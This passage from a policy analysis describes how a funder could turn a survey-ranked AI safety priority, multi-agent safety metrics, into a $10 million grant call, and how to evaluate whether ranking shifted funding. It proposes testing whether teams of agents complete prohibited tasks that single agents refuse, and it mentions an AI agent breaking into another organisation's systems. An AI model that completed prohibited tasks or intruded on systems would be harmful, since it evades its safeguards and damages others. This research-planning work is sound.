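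The list's owner needs paid time for at least two years and shouldn't be competing for the grants. Staley and colleagues describe a university-led JLA partnership in which a charity's chief executive acted as an "honest broker" because the charity had no stake in who did the research. IAPS is the obvious owner, since it ran the survey and has already cited it in advice to the US government. A laboratory that builds multi-agent tests would be a worse choice because it might compete for the grants.

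Organisers should also ask raters for permission to contact them later. IAPS collected its responses anonymously, so it may be unable to ask the seven people who rated this item what they meant. A survey can collect contact details and keep ratings confidential by storing the two separately.

### While the experts are ranking

After the experts submit their ratings, but before anyone sees the results, each funder should receive the items in random order and say whether it would fund each one, up to how much, and what might stop it. The owner should then publish the funders' answers beside the ranking without combining the two, so that the ranking doesn't simply reflect what funders already meant to support.

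Averaging interest across funders would also be misleading, because applicants need to know which funders are interested. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, names cooperation between advanced AI systems as one of its interests, so it might well pay for multi-agent metrics, but a funder that cares only about biological weapons would not.

Companies need a different question, because an outside funder mainly wants to know whether a company is already doing the work, and the company may not want to say. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard this is to establish from outside. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to study how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other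 developers move faster.

METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. A priority exercise could make a similar arrangement with companies. Each company would tell an assessor with inside access how many people work on an item, and the assessor would publish only a broad band, such as none, one to five, or more than five. Funders would want more detail, but the bands would show whether multi-agent metrics were neglected everywhere or only outside companies.

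### From a ranked item to a call

Staley and colleagues divide the work of turning a priority into a project into three parts: finding out which aspects remain unanswered, writing a focused question, and designing a study. The IAPS survey is a good starting point because respondents described in free text which indicators would best show progress in each area. Those answers could serve the same purpose as the original survey submissions in a JLA partnership.

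Schmidt Sciences sets out the joint call's agenda in four parts, with realistic test environments first because other results are hard to compare without them. The call concentrates on agents deployed by different parties, although in most current cases, according to the call, one party runs the whole team. A second funder could fill this gap by supporting research on teams run by one party. The owner would first have to check that nobody else is already doing this research, since the call leaves out some topics because others are studying them.

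The broad item could then become this question: how well do safety tests of single AI agents predict what a team of those agents will do when one organisation runs them all? A study would need to specify:

- the agents, such as teams of 5 to 50 built on at least three current models
- the test, a set of prohibited tasks given to the whole team
- the comparison, the same tasks given to agents working alone, with the same number of attempts in total
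- the outcome, how often the team completes a task that its members fail or refuse to do alone

The matching number of attempts matters. Suppose that a single agent wrongly completes a prohibited task 2% of the time. Twenty agents that never communicate would then have this chance of at least one completion:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

The increase from 2% to 33% comes only from the agents having more tries, so a study that compared the two figures would misleadingly suggest that teams are far more dangerous. The useful result is how much a real team exceeds 33%.

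The people who rated the item should then read the draft and say whether it still matches what they meant. Patients in a JLA exercise help write questions but rarely apply for the grants, whereas in AI safety the seven raters may be among the most likely applicants. Barring them from applying could exclude some of the best teams. It would be fairer to publish the draft for comment, so that nobody has a head start, and not let anyone who plans to apply judge the proposals.

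An illustrative budget is $10 million over two years, because that is the amount the raters had in mind when they scored tractability:

| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Agreeing the questions, including payment for raters' time | $100,000 |
| Two shared test environments | $2,000,000 |
| Five larger studies of about $800,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Five exploratory studies of up to $300,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Computing time and access to models | $1,200,000 |
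| Training and small grants for newcomers | $600,000 |
| Independent repeats of the main results | $300,000 |
| The owner's time and the yearly account | $200,000 |
| Coding grants for the evaluation | $100,000 |

A tenth of the money goes to follow-through and the rest to research. The award sizes follow the joint call, which offers up to $300,000 for exploratory work and up to $1 million for more ambitious projects. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences funds large projects through a series of one-year gifts that depend on progress. This funder could use the same rule to hold back most of the second year's money until the test environments work.

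The text of the call could run as follows:

- Question: the one above, with its comparison and outcome.
- Origin: seventh of the areas IAPS ranked, on seven people's ratings, with a summary of what respondents said would show progress.
- Not wanted: work that mainly makes teams of agents more capable, or tests in simple games with no plan for extending the results to real agents.
- Awards: two test environments, five larger studies and five exploratory ones, lasting one to two years.
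- Applicants: universities and non-profits in any country, with companies as partners.
- Judging: fit with the question, rigour, feasibility, the team, and whether companies would do the work anyway.
- Conditions: a public record of the project before it starts, and open tools unless releasing them would be dangerous.
- Reserve: the funder may leave money unspent if too few applications are good enough.

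Funders in this field can move quickly. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* is a call worth about $10 million on what countries other than the US and China can do about AI. Its first application takes under an hour, and the foundation promises a reply within four weeks and expects to decide within eight. At that speed, a call that opened in month 2 and closed in month 4 would lead to awards by month 6. But timetables can slip. Schmidt Sciences ran three AI safety calls in 2026 and planned to decide on two of them by the summer, but had announced no awards from any of the three by 1 November, according to the Bulletin.

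Narrow topics in AI safety can attract many applicants. More than 100 people applied to the first round of the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, and eight of them shared $132,000. Small grants may attract people who couldn't run a larger study, though, so the funder should track how many applications deserve funding. The budget above allows for 12 awards. If fewer than 12 applications are good enough, the funder should support only those and use the remaining time to build capacity.

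A JLA charity in the same position had a prevention priority but few researchers to study it, so it organised an international workshop to plan the work. A workshop on multi-agent metrics could pair people who build test environments with people who have questions to run in them. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers grants of up to $200,000 to people switching into AI safety and takes 12 days on average to decide. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on openly available models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Credits are useful to a team that already has researchers, but they don't help with a priority that nobody knows how to study.

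### What to record at 6, 12 and 24 months

| After | What to record | Reason to worry |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Funders' written answers; applications received and how many deserved funding; whether raters think the call kept their meaning | A funder that promised an answer hasn't given one, or there are fewer fundable applications than awards |
| 12 months | Grants and dollars on the item from any funder; when each team had its idea; whether it would have done the study anyway; whether the test environments work | Most teams had planned the work before the list came out |
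| 24 months | Results, including negative ones; independent repeats; use of the environments and tests by people who didn't build them; funding compared with near-miss items | Nobody outside the funded teams uses the results |

Two-year projects that start in month 6 won't finish until month 30, so the last row will include some interim results.

The yearly account should show, for every item on the list, each grant's size, funder and date, along with any refusals and the reasons for them. A count of projects would not show how much funding the priorities received. The JLA partnership on mild to moderate hearing loss identified nine projects on its priorities, but these ranged from studentships to a feasibility study, and none was necessarily large. One person should be responsible for updating the account. Two patients told Staley and colleagues that they struggled to find out what had happened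 to their priorities, and it was unclear who should have kept the information.

### Designing the evaluation in advance

The evaluation starts with a baseline count of the grants on each item in the 12 months before publication. This count is difficult because public records can be incomplete and can change later. The Bulletin notes that Coefficient Giving's grants database omits the funder's $160 million grant to Resolution. Some funders also add grants months late. The 2026 total recorded for the Long-Term Future Fund rose from $0.3 million to $0.69 million in two weeks, when seven older grants appeared. The Survival and Flourishing Fund cut the recommended total for its 2026 main round from $64.58 million to $63.13 million after announcing it.

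Grants entered late in the records can make funding appear to grow when it hasn't. If evaluators count the baseline year one month after it ends and the next year six months after it ends, the second count will include more of the late entries. They should count every year after the same delay and keep a dated copy of the records. They should also date each grant by its application deadline. Awards from the joint call may not appear until 2027, but applications closed in August 2026, so a list published in between can't have prompted those applications.

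AI safety has no counterpart to a trial registry, and the call's public-record condition is meant to partly fill that gap. Each entry would give the question, the list item, the start date and the main measure, with the result added later. If details could help someone misuse a model, the entry could give only the item and the dates. The record would make abandoned projects visible, at least among funders that adopted the rule.

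Large general grants are another problem for coders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces money from several funders for one organisation's research and its work to build up the field. Coders could not fairly credit all of it to a single item. They could instead give a low and a high figure for each item, as Furst and colleagues did for each pathogen. They should also count computing credits separately from cash. Nvidia has promised UK researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years, which could far exceed the cash spent on any item.

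Two people should code each grant without knowing which items made the list. This is easiest if they start before the list is published, since researchers in the field will see it soon afterwards. They should work from grant descriptions with any mention of the list removed, because an applicant who cites a priority may not be studying it.

The comparison group is the items that just missed the list, so organisers must set the cut-off in advance. O'Brien and colleagues say their top 15 includes only areas that averaged at least 4 on both importance and tractability, but two of the 15 scored below 4 on tractability. The discrepancy hardly matters to a reader looking for ideas, but under the stated cut-off, an evaluation would put those two areas in the comparison group.

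A single AI list will still have far too few items near the cut-off to detect a modest effect, since the same test in health would need hundreds of questions. Grants for different items also aren't independent when one funder makes many of them. But because there are only a few funders rather than hundreds, the evaluators can collect a sealed plan from each large funder before the ranking comes out, showing what it expects to spend on each item over the next year.

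Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that funders planned to spend $4 million on a listed item and an average of $4 million on each near miss, but actually spent $9 million on the listed item and an average of $7 million on each near miss.

listed item: $9 million − $4 million = $5 million above plan

near misses: $7 million − $4 million = $3 million above plan

estimated effect of listing: $5 million − $3 million = $2 million

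Subtracting the near misses removes growth that would have happened anyway, which matters in a field where budgets have tripled in a year. The estimate would be too high if the extra money was taken from the near misses. Funders could also write vague plans, or hear about the ranking early from advisers who took part in it. Even so, a sealed plan is better evidence of what a funder would have done than what its staff remember two years later.

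### How often to repeat the exercise

An AI safety priority list may not stay useful for years, as a health list can. Perez, Lagravere and colleagues (2025), in *Partnering with periodontal patients and care providers to establish research priorities*, scheduled two years, from September 2024 to August 2026, for an exercise on gum disease care that follows the JLA method. AI models changed a great deal over the same period. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that models are rapidly improving at the skills used in AI research and that those skills are becoming harder to measure. Items about metrics are therefore especially likely to need rewording.

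Surveys already go out of date within months. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey that closed on 15 July 2026, just before an AI agent broke into another organisation's systems, and one of the think tank's directors warns readers to keep that in mind. O'Brien and colleagues say new problems emerged between the end of their survey in March 2025 and its publication that May, and they would like to run a continuously updated version.

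A reasonable schedule would be a short check every six months and a full re-rating every year. At the six-month check, the owner and a few experts would remove answered items, reword outdated ones and add anything urgent. Existing grants would continue through these changes, because researchers can't hire people for a question that might be removed in six months. Tests of multi-agent behaviour may become too easy as models improve, so grants for them should include money for updates.

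Yearly ratings will be hard to sustain if only about one in ten experts replies, as in the IAPS survey. O'Brien and colleagues suggest paying participants, and 200 payments of $200 would cost $40,000. AI could also save time. Garry and colleagues describe a test in which ChatGPT produced health priorities remarkably similar to, but broader than, those from an exercise that took months. AI is therefore more useful for drafting the long list than for writing the final questions. It might have suggested some of the 16 directions that respondents to the IAPS survey named as missing from its 105 areas. People should still do the ranking, partly because funders and researchers are more likely to act on a list they helped to make.

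Frequent updates complicate the evaluation, because an item that just misses the list one year may make it the next and can then no longer serve as a comparison. Evaluators should give each item a permanent number and drop near misses from the comparison once they join the list. The cleanest results will therefore come from the first 12 months.

### Whether funders should bind themselves to the list

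There are strong reasons not to bind funders to the exercise's priorities. Seven people's ratings are a weak basis for spending $10 million, and some of the seven might receive the money. Experts also tend to favour problems they already study. If a funder with more than half of the outside money followed one survey, the survey's mistakes would affect the whole field, and few other funders could correct them. None of the charities in the JLA interviews had funded only listed priorities.

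A binding list also makes it harder to respond to good ideas that nobody listed. Thinking Machines Lab says it deliberately left its list of promising directions incomplete, and the joint call welcomes proposals that don't match its questions but serve the same goals. A stricter rule would also give researchers more reason to relabel their favourite projects to fit it.

But these objections apply mostly to binding a whole budget. The $10 million for multi-agent metrics would be 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026, so even a completely mistaken choice would affect little of its budget. Grantmakers who choose freely also make mistakes. Any money unspent after a year could return to the general budget.

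A promise to answer each item in writing takes even less work to keep. At half a day each, 15 items would take one person seven and a half working days. The answers could become a formality, but the yearly account would list them beside the grants that followed, making it easy to spot a funder that kept saying yes without funding the work.

The health evidence doesn't show how much money to reserve, because nobody has compared funders that bound themselves to a list with similar ones that didn't. Reserving a small sum would help the funder find out. If the sealed plans show after two years that the money only paid for grants the funder already meant to make, the funder should stop reserving money and keep the written answers.
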